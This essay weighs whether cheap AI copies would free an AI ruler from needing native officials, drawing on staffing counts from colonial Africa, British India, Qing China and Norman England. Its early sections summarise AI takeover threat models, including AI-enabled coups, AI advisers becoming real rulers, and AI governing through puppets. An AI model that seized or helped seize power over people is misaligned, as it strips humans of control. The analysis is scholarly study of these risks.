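# Whether cheap AI copies would remove the manpower constraint on ruling a conquered society

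## The manpower constraint and the claim that AI copies remove it

The manpower constraint is the limit on how many posts a conqueror can fill with its own staff when it has few trained people. Many empires faced it, and they usually responded by governing through people who were already there. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) make arguments which suggest that an AI ruler would escape the limit, because software can be copied quickly while an empire has to raise and train its officials. Whether it would depends partly on why conquerors kept local officials, and partly on whether the world's computer chips could run enough copies to fill the posts of a modern state.

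In the late 1930s, the British, French and Belgian colonies in Africa had barely 3,000 European administrators for nearly 90 million Africans, or about one for every 30,000 people (Richens 2009, *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'*). They were too few to govern alone, so chiefs and clerks did most of the governing. The Europeans relied on chieftainship, customary law and customary land tenure, whether or not their government professed a doctrine of ruling that way. Where a district had no chief, they created one, who was effective only if local people found him credible. According to a 1935 report that Richens quotes, before reorganising a people, officers were expected to trace its history, find out what remained of its institutions, and build from them an authority that the people would "accept and obey now".

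Colonial rulers depended on this help, so they had to concede some of what their officials wanted. Once officers had accepted custom as the basis of rule, they had to argue their own case in terms of custom, and Africans kept disputing what custom was. Colonial attempts to introduce individual rights to buy and sell land failed for this reason.

Native officials are people from the conquered society who administer it under the conqueror, whether they keep their old posts or take new ones. Supervisory posts are the upper posts from which a conqueror directs and checks an administration, such as a district officer's. Operating posts are the far more numerous posts held by the people who do the daily work, such as clerks, teachers, postmen and railwaymen.

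Comparing an empire's staff with an AI's requires counting supervisory and operating posts separately. Richens counted provincial administrators from official staff lists, so his figure of 3,000 covers supervisors and leaves out the people who carried the mail or taught in the schools. Replacing 3,000 district officers is a much smaller job than replacing everyone who worked under them. An AI that filled only the supervisory posts would be in roughly the same position as the colonial governments, with native officials doing the work below, except that it could have many more inspectors.

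### What it takes to run a copy

A language model is a kind of AI that reads and writes text. Once trained, it is a very large file of numbers. Copying the file is easy, but running it is expensive because every word the model reads or writes requires calculation on specialised chips. An AI instance is one running copy of a model, working on its own tasks. One instance might answer a tax appeal while another, started from the same file, checks a land register.

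AI models process text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average. Inference compute is the computing capacity used to run trained models rather than to train them, and it limits how many AI officials can work at once. For illustration, if a data center could process a million tokens a second and an official's job used fifty tokens a second, it could run 20,000 such officials at once. Running more would require more chips or a way to do the job with fewer tokens.

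Jobs will differ in how much compute they use. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website written with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that decisions at the top of a firm are so valuable that Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on inference compute for the chief executive's role alone. A provincial governor would presumably warrant more compute than a filing clerk, which is another reason to keep the supervisory posts apart from the operating ones. It also means that a count of AI instances can't be read directly as a count of officials.

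A binding constraint is the scarcest input, which limits the whole system until more of it is available. A district with ten trained officers and four horses can send only four officers on tour, and an eleventh officer would not raise that number. If the usual account is right, manpower was a binding constraint on conquerors. Removing it would make some other shortage the limit, and that limit might be loose or nearly as tight as the old one.

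### The claim, premise by premise

Stated in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Conquerors kept native officials because they had too few people of their own.
2. An AI can multiply as fast as the supply of chips allows.
3. The copies can do officials' work.
4. So an AI ruler would not need native officials.

The conclusion follows only if "because" in premise 1 means "only because". Suppose the chiefs also supplied something that no number of extra Europeans could, such as knowledge of who held which field, or the obedience of villagers who would not take orders from a stranger. Then a conqueror with unlimited staff would still have wanted chiefs, and so might an AI. Richens quotes Karen Fields, who gives both reasons. For a colonial state that was "born illegitimate" and always short of money, the chiefs' legitimacy was the "best available makeshift". AI copies would ease the shortage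 of staff that came with the shortage of money, but it is much less clear that they would help with the lack of legitimacy.

Testing premise 1 therefore requires counting the administrators that conquerors had, in empires beyond Africa as well, and checking whether scarcity was the reason native officials stayed in office or one of several.

Premise 2 is close to a truism. Its substance depends entirely on how many chips there are and how many instances they could run at once, so it needs an estimate of the stock of chips. Premise 3 needs a count of the posts in a modern state and a way to convert instances into officials. It is most plausible for desk work, meaning work that a person can do wholly through documents, data and conversation. It is least plausible for posts that require physical presence, such as a postman's, because delivering letters takes a robot or a person.

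The conclusion can fail even if all three premises hold, because the next binding constraint may be chips, electricity, physical work or the difficulty of keeping millions of instances working toward the same goals. A ruler may also keep officials it no longer needs, because they are already there and cost little.

### Who has argued for which part

The copying premise goes back at least to Shulman (2010), whose *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* considered programs that closely imitate human brains and can replace human labour in almost every economic niche. Such programs would be cheap to copy, and he argued that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. His argument covers both the numbers and the discipline that an AI administration would need, but it concerns emulated brains, which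 are a different technology from language models.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the copying premise to the state. It argues that human expertise takes years of training and can't be copied directly, whereas an AI can be copied for the price of the computing. Replacing officials would matter, the paper argues, because every state now depends on people, from the clerks who apply the rules to the soldiers who can refuse an order. Even a totalitarian government needs people for its security forces. This dependence keeps states at least loosely tied to what people want. AI officials, if their masters managed to control them, would not build their own power bases or take bribes. The paper describes a slow process in which existing states hand over functions to AI because it is cheaper and because rival states are doing the same. This process involves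 no conquest, so it does not include the case of a new ruler governing a foreign population with a handful of staff.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on the seizure of power, in April 2025. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a working population, which spreads power around, and that advanced AI would end this dependence. A leader could replace personnel with AI systems loyal to him alone, strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force, and he could also discard the people who had helped him into power. Manpower constrains ordinary governments as well as conquerors. Forethought notes that these governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff, and that cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers to the full.

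The report estimates that by 2030, AI companies could likely afford to run millions or billions of AI copies. Its more detailed calculation gives 1 to 10 billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person, which is equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. These figures rest on the demanding assumption that the AI would get as much done per unit of computation as a human brain does. If it needed a hundred times more computation, the numbers would fall a hundredfold.

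This supports the claim about conquered societies less than it first appears to. Forethought defines the AI under discussion as better than the top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing control, including public administration, and able to run robots that replace manual labourers, so the report assumes premise 3 and gives it no independent support. The ruler in its scenarios is also a human, usually a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company, who takes over a country from the inside. Such a person inherits a working administration and its files, and can replace the staff without hurry. The argument also depends more on loyalty than on numbers, because the coup leader's problem is that his officials might refuse him. The conqueror in premise 1 has hardly any officials of his own to begin with.

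The historical half of the claim draws partly on *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Kokotajlo treats the Iberian conquests of the sixteenth century as a model of how a small force can win. He recounts that Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, took the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled the capital through him for a time. For his final assault on the city in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Pizarro, with 168 soldiers, seized the Inca emperor and later ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca. The Portuguese commander Afonso captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 but left the empires behind them alone, so he presumably did not have to fill most of the posts that ruling an empire requires.

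Kokotajlo concludes that an AI would need only some advantage in technology and strategic cunning, not overwhelming power, to take over the world. He acknowledges that he is not a historian and calls the piece just a blog post. When readers objected that disease accounted for much of the conquistadors' success, he added a caveat, but he withdrew it after reading three long books on the subject. That dispute is about how the Spaniards won, so it does not address the manpower constraint, which applies after the victory.

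None of the conquerors in Kokotajlo's cases escapes the manpower constraint at that later stage. The conquistadors worked through hostages, allies and puppets from start to finish. This was risky, as Manco Inca showed when he escaped, raised a rebellion and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements before giving up. Kokotajlo imagines something similar with AI, in which a human faction with AI advisers defeats the other humans. The advisers become the real rulers and use the people who obey them to put down those who don't. An AI in this position would govern through natives, as Cortés did. The essay gives precedents for small forces winning, but if anything it counts against the conclusion that an AI ruler would not need native officials.

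The philosopher Adam Bales offers a more general caution in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that AI systems will acquire a great deal of power, but argues that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting such empowerment is speculative. He describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI systems are capable enough to overpower people but not better than them at everything, so they still have something to gain from human labour. He adds in a note that an AI might be strong at seizing power but weak in other respects, and so still benefit from human work. He also points out that force may not be the best way to get that work, since people tend to fight back against it, and that an AI might do better to trade with people or pay them.

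Bales doesn't discuss officials, but the argument applies to them fairly directly. An AI inside the zone, like the 3,000 Europeans, could hold the country but would be better off with local people running it. The claim that AI copies would make native officials unnecessary assumes an AI above the zone, at least in administration. That could happen, but it is a much larger assumption than that an AI could win a war, and someone can accept a story of AI conquest without accepting it.

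A brief search found no published test of the whole claim. *What fully automated firms will look like* comes closest, with a hypothetical in which copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. In this scenario, only the supply of chips limits how much the copies can oversee. But they supervise staff who chose to work at the firm, not a conquered population, and the essay gives only a 25 per cent chance that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

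## Counting the administrators that past conquerors had

The number of subjects per administrator depends on which posts count as administrative and which people count as the conqueror's own, and either choice can double or halve it. British India in 1932 had one European official for every 320,000 people if only the top service counts, but one for every 39,000 if the other senior services, the railways and the post office count too.

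Usable records survive for British India, colonial Africa, and China under the Qing, the dynasty that ruled after the Manchu conquest of the seventeenth century. The main difficulty is deciding which layer of the administration to count in India, which borderline posts to count in Africa, and which borderline people to count in China.

### British India: which layer to count

In 1933 the Duchess of Atholl, a member of the House of Commons, asked the Secretary of State for India how many British and Indian officers served in the main Indian services. The written answer, published in Hansard, the UK Parliament's official record, is about as clear a count as is available on this subject.

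The Indian Civil Service stood at the top of the administration. Ewing's *Administering India* describes it as a tiny elite whose strength the government restricted to the number "absolutely necessary to fill the supervising and controlling offices". Its officers surrounded the Viceroy, dominated the provincial governments and were responsible for all government activity in some 250 districts. In 1932 it had 843 European and 465 Indian members. The 1931 census counted roughly 270 million people in the provinces under direct British rule, including Burma, so the average district had about a million people, and the service had between three and four Europeans per district. Some of those Europeans worked in the capitals, so the number working in each district was lower.

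Four other senior services did more specialised work. The police had 528 European officers in 1932, the forest service 217, the civil side of the medical service 195 and the engineers 329. Together with the Indian Civil Service, these services had 2,112 Europeans and 1,108 Indians, or one European for about every 128,000 people.

Europeans held about two-thirds of the posts in the five senior services but well under 1 per cent of the jobs in the railways and in posts and telegraphs. The railways employed 4,516 Europeans, 13,544 Anglo-Indians (people of mixed European and Indian descent) and 712,159 Indians. Posts and telegraphs employed 270 Europeans, 2,410 Anglo-Indians and 104,713 Indians.

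To staff the supervisory layer, the five senior services, entirely with its own people, Britain would have needed another 1,108 officers. To staff the operating layer, the railways and the post office, it would have needed over 800,000 more people. This split is rough, because the Hansard answer doesn't divide railway staff by grade, and some of the 712,159 Indians must have supervised others. But a very large number of them would have to have been supervisors to change the comparison.

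The Europeans already in India could not have made up the difference either. Wedgwood Benn, as Secretary of State for India, told the Commons that the 1921 census had counted 156,637 of them, made up of 97,813 men, 32,950 women and 25,874 children under 16. That was fewer than one person in 1,500. If all the men had worked on the railways, they would have filled about 13 per cent of the railway jobs that year.

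The staff totals look exact, but differences in who was counted are probably a bigger problem than clerical error. Ewing writes that the Indian Civil Service never had more than 1,200 members, while the Hansard answer gives 1,387 for 1922 and 1,308 for 1932. The two agree if she meant Europeans, who numbered 1,179 and 843 in those years, but her sentence describes the whole service. The Hansard answer is the better guide, though it is incomplete because the government had no information on the composition of the customs service. Its railway figures also include lines managed by private companies, so not all of those 730,000 people worked for the state.

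The categories are less precise than the counts. The census figure covers "Europeans and allied races", which included Armenians. Anglo-Indians have a separate column for the railways and the post office but not for the senior services, so any in the senior services are counted as either European or Indian. Adding Anglo-Indians to the Europeans would quadruple the "European" staff of the railways and multiply that of the post office by ten, but the combined share would still be only about 2.5 per cent in each department.

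The count also depends on the year chosen. Between 1922 and 1932 the Indian Civil Service lost 336 Europeans and gained 257 Indians, which took the European share from 85 to 64 per cent. The service shrank by only 79 people, but the number of subjects per European rose because Indian officials were moving into supervisory posts. The small number of Europeans in 1932 therefore partly reflects a change in who held the posts.

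### Colonial Africa: which posts to include

Richens had a harder job than the Duchess of Atholl because he wanted comparable figures for 33 colonies under three European powers. He counted only the officers who ran the countryside. In British colonies, these were provincial commissioners or residents, district officers, their assistants and the cadets in training. In French colonies, he counted the equivalent ranks, from chief administrator down to trainee. He left out the central government offices and the technical departments, whose European staff lived mostly in the new colonial towns.

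For most British colonies he took the numbers from *An African Survey*, Malcolm Hailey's 1938 reference work. He used colonial government publications for Sudan, Southern Rhodesia and South West Africa, and the French ministry of colonies' 1936 annual for the French territories. Much of the work was counting names on staff lists one by one. He then divided each colony's African population by its number of administrators. He left out the Portuguese, Spanish and Italian colonies, whose administrations were built differently, but the 33 colonies he counted still held about 90 per cent of the people under European control south of the Sahara.

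The average was 27,940 Africans per administrator. The British colonies averaged 37,374, the French 25,209 and the Belgian 18,444. Individual colonies ranged from 5,843 in the French Congo to 203,076 in Niger.

Both ends of that range are rough estimates. The French sources gave Richens a total for each of the two big federations in 1936 but no breakdown by territory, so he estimated one from the staff lists of other years. Niger had 5 of French West Africa's 386 administrators in 1921. Applying the same share to the 483 administrators of 1936 gives 6, the number used to calculate the ratio of 203,076. If Niger had nine, the ratio would drop to about 135,000. For the French Congo, he averaged the territory's shares in 1913 and 1951. Using only the 1913 share would give roughly 5,100 Africans per administrator, and using only the 1951 share would give roughly 7,100. The exact figures are therefore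 unreliable, but Niger's ratio remains far higher than the French Congo's under any such adjustment.

The number of administrators in the Belgian Congo depends on which posts are counted. In 1970 the historian Michael Crowder, citing Hailey, wrote that the colony had 316 administrators in 1936, or one for about every 35,000 Africans. Many later scholars repeated the figure. But the Belgian territorial service had two grades, and the figure covered only the 316 officials, not the 412 agents. The agents were all European, many had university degrees, and they mainly carried out censuses and public works. Richens argues that they belong in the count, partly because Hailey himself thought the Congo authorities would hesitate to give powers to the chiefs while they had this cheap and efficient European service. Including the agents brings the total to 728 administrators, or one for every 15,084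 Africans.

Counting the Congo's 412 agents as administrators therefore more than halves the colony's ratio of Africans to administrators, and moves it from thinly administered by African standards to rather closely administered. Across the continent, Richens's colony-by-colony numbers add up to 3,106 administrators and 87.6 million Africans, or about 28,000 Africans per administrator. Without the 412 agents, the ratio would be about 32,500.

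His decision seems right for his purpose of measuring how much the Europeans had to rely on African collaborators, because an agent who takes a census is doing work that a chief's clerk would otherwise do. Someone counting the people who could give orders to a chief might reasonably leave the agents out.

A wider definition would have changed the count far more. In Nigeria in 1937 there were 353 administrators on the staff list, but the colony employed 2,048 Europeans in total. That is one administrator for every 56,000 Nigerians, and one European employee for fewer than 10,000. The second ratio is more comparable to the Indian count that includes the railways and post office.

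Richens acknowledges that the lists overstate how many men were at work in the districts, because they include officers on leave or off sick and, in some colonies, officers on loan to the central ministries. Counting by hand also introduces mistakes. For Nigeria in 1920, an earlier historian, Anthony Kirk-Greene, gave 331 administrators, 25 per cent more than the 265 Richens found in that year's list. Richens's figure fits better with the 239 of 1919 and the 288 of 1921, but the size of the disagreement is a reason to treat such counts with caution.

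The population figures may be even less reliable. Richens quotes S. H. Frankel, an economist of the period, who thought any calculation using them amounted to "informed guesses". By the mid-1930s the Belgian Congo, Ruanda-Urundi, Sudan and French Togoland, which held nearly a quarter of the people in the 33 colonies, had never had a formal census. The average of 27,940 is best read as somewhere between 20,000 and 40,000.

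As in India, the number of people per administrator in Nigeria varied over time. It fell from about 63,000 in 1912 to 44,000 in 1929, then rose to 56,000 by 1937 after cuts during the Depression.

The African count covers only European administrators. Every colonial administration also employed Africans, usually as clerks, translators or messengers, but Richens found no case before the Second World War of an African in the administration proper. He gives no total for the clerks and messengers, or for the chiefs. A partial figure comes from Nigeria, where the police alone had 2,324 men in 1937, the vast majority of them African, or more than six for every European administrator.

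### Qing China: who counts as a conqueror

The Manchus, from the forests and plains north-east of China, took Beijing in 1644. They organised their own people into the Eight Banners, hereditary units that served as an army and also administered the soldiers and their families. Everyone in the banners, children included, belonged to a company. The rest of the population, nearly all of them Han Chinese, came under the ordinary county government.

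In *Manchus and Han*, Rhoads estimates the late Qing banner population from the number of soldiers. There were about 130,000 soldiers and officers in the banners around Beijing, 20,000 bondservants (hereditary household servants with companies of their own), 110,000 men in the provincial garrisons and perhaps 40,000 in frontier detachments, for a total of 300,000. Genealogies and village registers suggest that only about one male in ten was a soldier or an official. Adding an equal number of women gives twenty banner people per soldier, or six million in all, slightly more than 1 per cent of China's population.

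The one-in-ten ratio is the weak step. Company registers from the Beijing area in 1904 suggest about one soldier for every two adult men, while another historian, Wang Zhonghan, put the figure at one in fifteen by the late 1840s. The same calculation with those ratios gives anything from 1.2 million adults to 9 million. There is some support for Rhoads's middle value. Banner records from the north-eastern territory of Fengtian in 1910 show that soldiers and officials made up 4.9 per cent of banner people, and Chinese revolutionaries of the time regularly spoke of five million Manchus. But the genealogies and the village registers also come from the north-east, and about half the soldiers lived in Beijing, where the only direct evidence Rhoads cites points to a much smaller population.

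The uncertainty matters little here, because even nine million would have been a very small minority. *A Demographic estimate of the population of the Qing eight banners* (Elliott, Campbell and Lee, 2016) likewise describes the Manchus and their banner allies as a tiny group beside the general Chinese population. But the Qing still had millions of banner people to draw on, while the British had fewer than 160,000 Europeans in India. By Rhoads's account, most of the banner men had no salaried post. This surplus makes it less likely that Han officials stayed simply because the Qing had too few people of their own.

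The Qing reserved most posts in the capital for members of particular groups. Rhoads reports a study by Chen Wenshi of 2,277 posts in the fourteen most important central agencies. The Qing reserved 1,559 of these (68 per cent) for bannermen and 416 (18 per cent) for Han, and left 302 unspecified. In most agencies the two groups shared the highest posts about equally, and bannermen were the majority because they had more of the middle and lower posts. The Board of Revenue alone had 141 posts for Manchu-language scribes, who translated and copied documents and were always bannermen. Many of the 1,559 posts were therefore closer to clerkships than to district officers' posts, and some of the work existed only because the dynasty kept its records in two languages.

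Outside the capital, bannermen held a smaller share of posts at each lower rank. Over the whole dynasty, they made up 57 per cent of governors-general, who usually oversaw more than one province, and 48 per cent of governors. They were 28 to 29 per cent of provincial finance commissioners and judges, 21 per cent of prefects, and 6 per cent of county magistrates.

The magistrate is the nearest Chinese equivalent of a district officer. At the end of the eighteenth century China had 1,281 counties and 221 departments, each under a magistrate responsible for about 200,000 people, according to *Summing up Naquin/Rawski, chapters 1&2*, a set of University of Oregon course notes on a history of the period. That implies a population of about 300 million. If 6 per cent of the 1,502 magistrates were bannermen, there were about 90 bannermen, one for every 3.3 million people, and some 1,410 Han. The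 6 per cent is an average over more than two and a half centuries, so the 90 only illustrates the scale and could easily be wrong by a third in any given year.

These figures all count bannermen as conquerors, but some bannermen were Han. The Manchus at first enslaved the Han they captured while overrunning southern Manchuria before 1644. From 1642 they enrolled these captives in eight separate Han banners, the Hanjun, and later added prisoners from the conquest of China itself. Members of the Hanjun were legally banner people despite their Han descent, and the dynasty appointed them to posts that ordinary Han could not hold.

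According to the Oregon notes, only 16 per cent of bannermen were ethnically Manchu in 1648, four years after the fall of Beijing. The proportion later rose, partly because the Qianlong emperor, who reigned from 1735 to 1796, discharged many Hanjun from the banners and had them reclassified as civilians. The families he discharged would then have counted as subjects rather than conquerors. For the late Qing, Rhoads puts the Manchu banners at about 60 per cent of the banner force and divides the rest roughly equally between Mongols and Hanjun.

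Even the Manchu banners contained 37 companies of Mongols, six of Koreans, one of Russians and one of Tibetans, as well as individual Han.

How much this matters depends on the post. At the capital, only 108 of the 1,559 reserved places were for Hanjun and 196 for Mongols. Removing both groups leaves 1,255, still more than half of all the posts in Chen's study. The effect is much larger among governors-general. According to the Oregon notes, after 1667 half were Manchu, a quarter were other bannermen and a quarter were ordinary Han, so the conquerors' share is 50 or 75 per cent, depending on whether the other bannermen are counted. The upper figure is hard to reconcile with the 57 per cent that Rhoads gives for all bannermen over the whole dynasty. Part of the gap may come from the period after 1851, when the banner share of these posts fell to about 35 per cent.

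Historians who classify officials by name face the same problem with each man. Kessler, in *Ethnic Composition of Provincial Leadership During the Ch'ing Dynasty* (1969), classified all 1,301 men who served as governor or governor-general, excluding those who only acted in the post. He found at least 27 bannermen whom the official history of the banners had missed. Several standard sources list one governor as a native of Shanghai without mentioning that he belonged to a Chinese banner. Some Han in Manchu banners took Manchu names, and some Manchus took Chinese ones. Where Kessler could identify a Han in a Manchu banner, he counted him as a Chinese bannerman. The 27 known omissions are about 2 per cent of the 1,301 men, a small effect compared with that of deciding whether to count Han bannermen with the conquerors or the conquered.

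There is a good case for counting the Hanjun with the conquerors when the question is manpower. The Qing treated them as their own in appointments, pay and law, and enrolling them was one way to loosen the manpower constraint. When the question is whether strangers could run China without local knowledge, it makes more sense to count them as natives, at least in the early decades, because they knew Chinese and the Manchus often did not.

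Better counts are possible for Qing China. *Big Data for the Study of Qing Officialdom* describes a database built from quarterly rosters of government personnel, which list officials of all ranks from the county offices upward. Work on these rosters puts the number of formal civil appointments at about 13,000 at any one time between 1830 and 1911. The clerks and runners who did the daily work of a county office held no such appointments, so the count for China, like those for Africa, leaves out most of the people who carried out routine administration.

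### The three counts together

If we count the officials whose role was closest to a district officer's, colonial Africa had one European for about 28,000 people, British India had one for about 320,000, and Qing China had one bannerman for about 3.3 million. The African and Chinese ratios differ by more than a hundredfold, which is far too much for the errors in the sources to explain.

Much of the difference in the number of subjects per conquering administrator comes from how far up the conqueror let native officials rise. In Africa, Europeans held all the administrative posts that Richens counted. In India they held about two-thirds of the top service, and in China bannermen held one magistracy in sixteen or seventeen. India had one member of the Indian Civil Service, European or Indian, for every 206,000 people, and China had one magistrate, bannerman or not, for every 200,000. A high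 number of subjects per conquering administrator can therefore mean either that the conqueror was short of people or that he was content to give the posts to others.

The population figures for India and China in the table are round numbers. The Chinese figure is for the end of the eighteenth century, but the shares of posts cover longer or later periods. The last column includes only native staff in the services named in each row, so it leaves out village headmen, chiefs and most clerks.

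| Administration | Subjects | Conqueror's administrators | Subjects per administrator | Native staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British India, 1932: Indian Civil Service | 270 million | 843 Europeans | 320,000 | 465 Indians |
| British India, 1932: five senior services | 270 million | 2,112 Europeans | 128,000 | 1,108 Indians |
| British India, 1932: senior services, railways and posts | 270 million | 6,898 Europeans | 39,000 | 817,980 Indians, plus 15,954 Anglo-Indians |
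| Colonial Africa, about 1937: 33 colonies | 87.6 million | 3,106 Europeans | 27,940 (Richens's average) | None in the administration proper; no total for clerks and messengers |
| Belgian Congo, 1936: officials only | 11 million | 316 Europeans | 35,000 | No total |
| Belgian Congo, 1936: officials and agents | 11 million | 728 Europeans | 15,000 | No total |
| Qing China: fourteen capital agencies | 300 million | 1,559 bannermen | 190,000 | 416 Han, with 302 posts unspecified |
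| Qing China: county magistrates | 300 million | About 90 bannermen | 3.3 million | About 1,410 Han |

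## Checking whether scarcity was the reason native officials stayed

Conquerors had few administrators of their own, but that alone does not explain why native officials stayed in office. A conqueror could have had any of four reasons for keeping them:

1. He has too few people of his own to fill the posts.
2. He could find the people but does not want to pay for them.
3. The officials know things he does not, such as the language, the tax rolls and who holds which field.
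4. People obey a familiar chief or emperor more readily than they obey a stranger.

A shortage of people and a shortage of money both leave a conqueror with a small staff, but we can tell them apart when the supply of people and the supply of money vary separately. If money was the problem, a conqueror would cut staff in a slump, even with plenty of candidates for the jobs. If he needed native officials' knowledge, he would depend on them most in the early years, and capable outsiders would struggle to replace them. If he needed obedience, he would keep the officials his subjects respected even when he had staff and money to spare, and he would have little reason to keep the ones they hated.

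### Colonial Africa: a shortage of people or of money

The best numerical evidence for scarcity comes from Richens. He compared staffing in 14 British colonies with how much each relied on African institutions, as measured by another scholar, Lange. Lange used the share of court cases in 1955 that went to customary courts, which applied African custom with the colonial government's recognition. The share ran from under 40 per cent in the Gambia and Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) to over 90 per cent in Nigeria. It tended to be higher where there were fewer European administrators per head.

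This fits the scarcity explanation, but 14 colonies is a small sample, and the staff figures are almost twenty years older than the court figures. The customary courts' share also had a very strong negative correlation (−0.88) with the size of the European population. Richens suggests that settlers may have made ruling through chiefs less desirable politically, in which case the pattern could owe as much to what settlers wanted as to the number of district officers.

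Karen Fields's work on Zambia and Malawi largely avoids this problem because it compares each colony with its own past. The British formally introduced indirect rule, or governing through native authorities, in Zambia in 1929 and in Malawi in 1933. According to Richens, Fields argues that the new doctrine made no difference in practice. Officers had relied on Africans more before then, when there were even fewer officers. If the doctrine had been the cause, reliance should have risen after its introduction.

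Lord Hailey thought the Belgian Congo was slower to entrust powers to chiefs because of its European agents, which also supports the scarcity explanation. But the Congo may have relied less on chiefs because these Europeans were cheap to employ, not because Belgium had more people to send.

Money also explains much of the staffing elsewhere. Colonial governments had to fund themselves from local revenue, which limited how many officers they could hire. In eight British colonies the number of administrators rose by 25 per cent between 1925 and 1930, then fell by about 5 per cent over the next five years as the Depression cut export earnings. Nigeria and Kenya lost around 15 per cent. Salaried government posts can hardly have lacked applicants during the Depression, so the budget was what limited hiring.

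Richens also tested what explained the differences between colonies in the number of administrators per 100,000 Africans. Revenue per head alone explained about a fifth of the variation. He then added three measures of how hard colonial policy pressed on African society: the number of Europeans, the number of Africans working for wages, and the profits leaving the colony. This model explained over 70 per cent of the variation, though the measure of profits was not statistically significant. Revenue, wage earners and the governor's salary were together enough to explain three-quarters of the variation.

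The governor's salary stands in for the quality of the officials a colony attracted. Colonies with better-paid governors had fewer administrators, which suggests that good officers could partly make up for small numbers. The result for wage earners also complicates the scarcity account, because it fits Richens's expectation that governments would need more officers where they took land or pushed Africans into working for Europeans. The number of administrators a colony needed therefore depended on what its rulers were trying to do. A staff large enough to collect a tax and keep the peace would have been far too small to change who owned the land.

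### What chiefs supplied besides labour

Colonial officials often said they valued chiefs because their people obeyed them. Cameron, who governed Tanganyika, called Africans' loyalties to their own institutions "one of the most valuable possessions which we have inherited". After conquering West Africa, the French tolerated slavery and even slave trading there because they depended on the acquiescence of African elites. They seem unlikely to have made such a large concession just to reduce the number of clerks they needed.

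Northern and southern Nigeria offer a rough test. The north had Muslim emirates with established courts and bureaucracies, while political authority in much of the south was more fragmented. Just before the British merged the two territories in 1914, each had a little over 60,000 Africans per administrator. By 1938 the north still had about 64,000, but the south's figure had fallen to 45,000. The south also had one policeman for about every 5,800 people, against one for every 13,500 in the north. Richens takes this as a sign that the emirs could supply more traditional authority than the southern chiefs. He also points to the south's cocoa exports, which gave it more revenue, although some of it went north.

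The pattern did not hold across the continent. Richens found that societies that had been more centralised before the conquest were not more thinly staffed with European officers, as they should have been if strong chiefs had reduced the need for them. Customary courts heard a larger share of cases where pre-colonial states had been less developed (a correlation of −0.40), the opposite of what we would expect if colonial governments relied on chiefs only where people already respected them. They seem to have relied on chiefs nearly everywhere, suitable or not, which suggests they did so out of necessity.

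A shortage of officers only partly explains why the British ruled through chiefs. A government that merely lacked staff could have hired any literate African to run a district, whatever his ancestry. The British instead found or created chiefs whom the community would accept, because they also thought that authority had to look familiar to work.

Ruling through chiefs also shielded the government from local disputes, which adding more Europeans could not have done. People who disagreed over land or over who was the rightful chief fought with one another, whereas a British officer in the chief's place would have become their target. An official in the Gold Coast (now Ghana) reported in 1930 that disturbances there invariably took the form of "faction fights".

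Local knowledge is harder to separate from authority, because chiefs claimed both. Officers depended on Africans to tell them what custom was and could not easily check the answers. One official in the same colony complained that real knowledge of old traditions was small, but that manufacturing new ones had become "a rural industry". More officers could have cross-examined more witnesses, but those witnesses would still have had land or office at stake.

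### India: a small service by design

The Indian Civil Service doesn't fit the scarcity account well. The government deliberately kept it small and, as Ewing describes, left the lower ranks to clerks and provincial staff recruited in India. It filled the top posts by competitive examination, which makes sense only if candidates outnumber places. For a long time it held the examination only in London, which made entry much harder for Indians, and it later added one in Allahabad.

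Britain therefore planned from the start for a few British officers to supervise a very large Indian staff, rather than turning to Indians after running out of its own people. Cost and language were probably major reasons. A British clerk would have wanted a higher salary and a passage home, and he would have had to learn Urdu or Tamil before he could read the files.

The later change in the service's ranks is a better test, because it concerns the supervisory posts, where Britain needed the fewest people. According to a minister's figures in Hansard, the government appointed 273 Europeans and 20 Indians to the service from 1910 to 1915, and 139 Europeans and 68 Indians from 1919 to 1922. The Indian share of appointments rose from 7 to 33 per cent, and in 1921 Indian appointments outnumbered European ones by 39 to 38.

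These figures alone can't show whether the change came from politics or from a shortage of British candidates. Indian appointments rose by about 14 a year between the two periods, while European appointments fell by about 11, so a shortage after the First World War could account for much of the change. But in August 1917, before that shortage, the British government announced that it would bring more Indians into every branch of the administration and move gradually towards self-government. It was responding to Indian demands for a share of power, at a time when it depended on Indian soldiers and money for the war.

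More British officers would not have met that demand and would probably have made the grievance worse. Similarly, China's Qing dynasty had bannermen to spare, but it left most county magistracies to Han officials, which gave the educated Chinese elite a stake in its rule. Giving more of those jobs to bannermen would have taken that stake away.

### Norman England: new lords in old institutions

After conquering England in 1066, William of Normandy replaced the people at the top but kept the institutions they had run. The kingdom had perhaps two million people. Historians often estimate that around 8,000 Normans and other continental settlers came, though nobody counted them. Domesday Book, the survey of landholding that William ordered in 1085, shows that English lords held only about 5 per cent of the land south of the river Tees. Of some 180 landholders with estates worth more than £100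 a year, just two were English. By then, most sheriffs, the king's chief officers in the counties, were also Normans.

At first William left many English lords in place. He claimed to be the lawful heir of Edward the Confessor, the last king of the old line, and promised the citizens of London that they would keep the laws of Edward's day. Several years of rebellions followed, and he confiscated the rebels' land and gave it to his followers.

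The conquerors kept the shires, or counties, and their subdivisions, the hundreds, along with the courts of both and the system for assessing the land tax. These institutions were useful to any king, and keeping them suited William's claim to be Edward's heir. Running them also required English people. For the Domesday survey, royal commissioners took sworn evidence from a jury in every hundred. Half the jurors on the surviving lists from Cambridgeshire were English.

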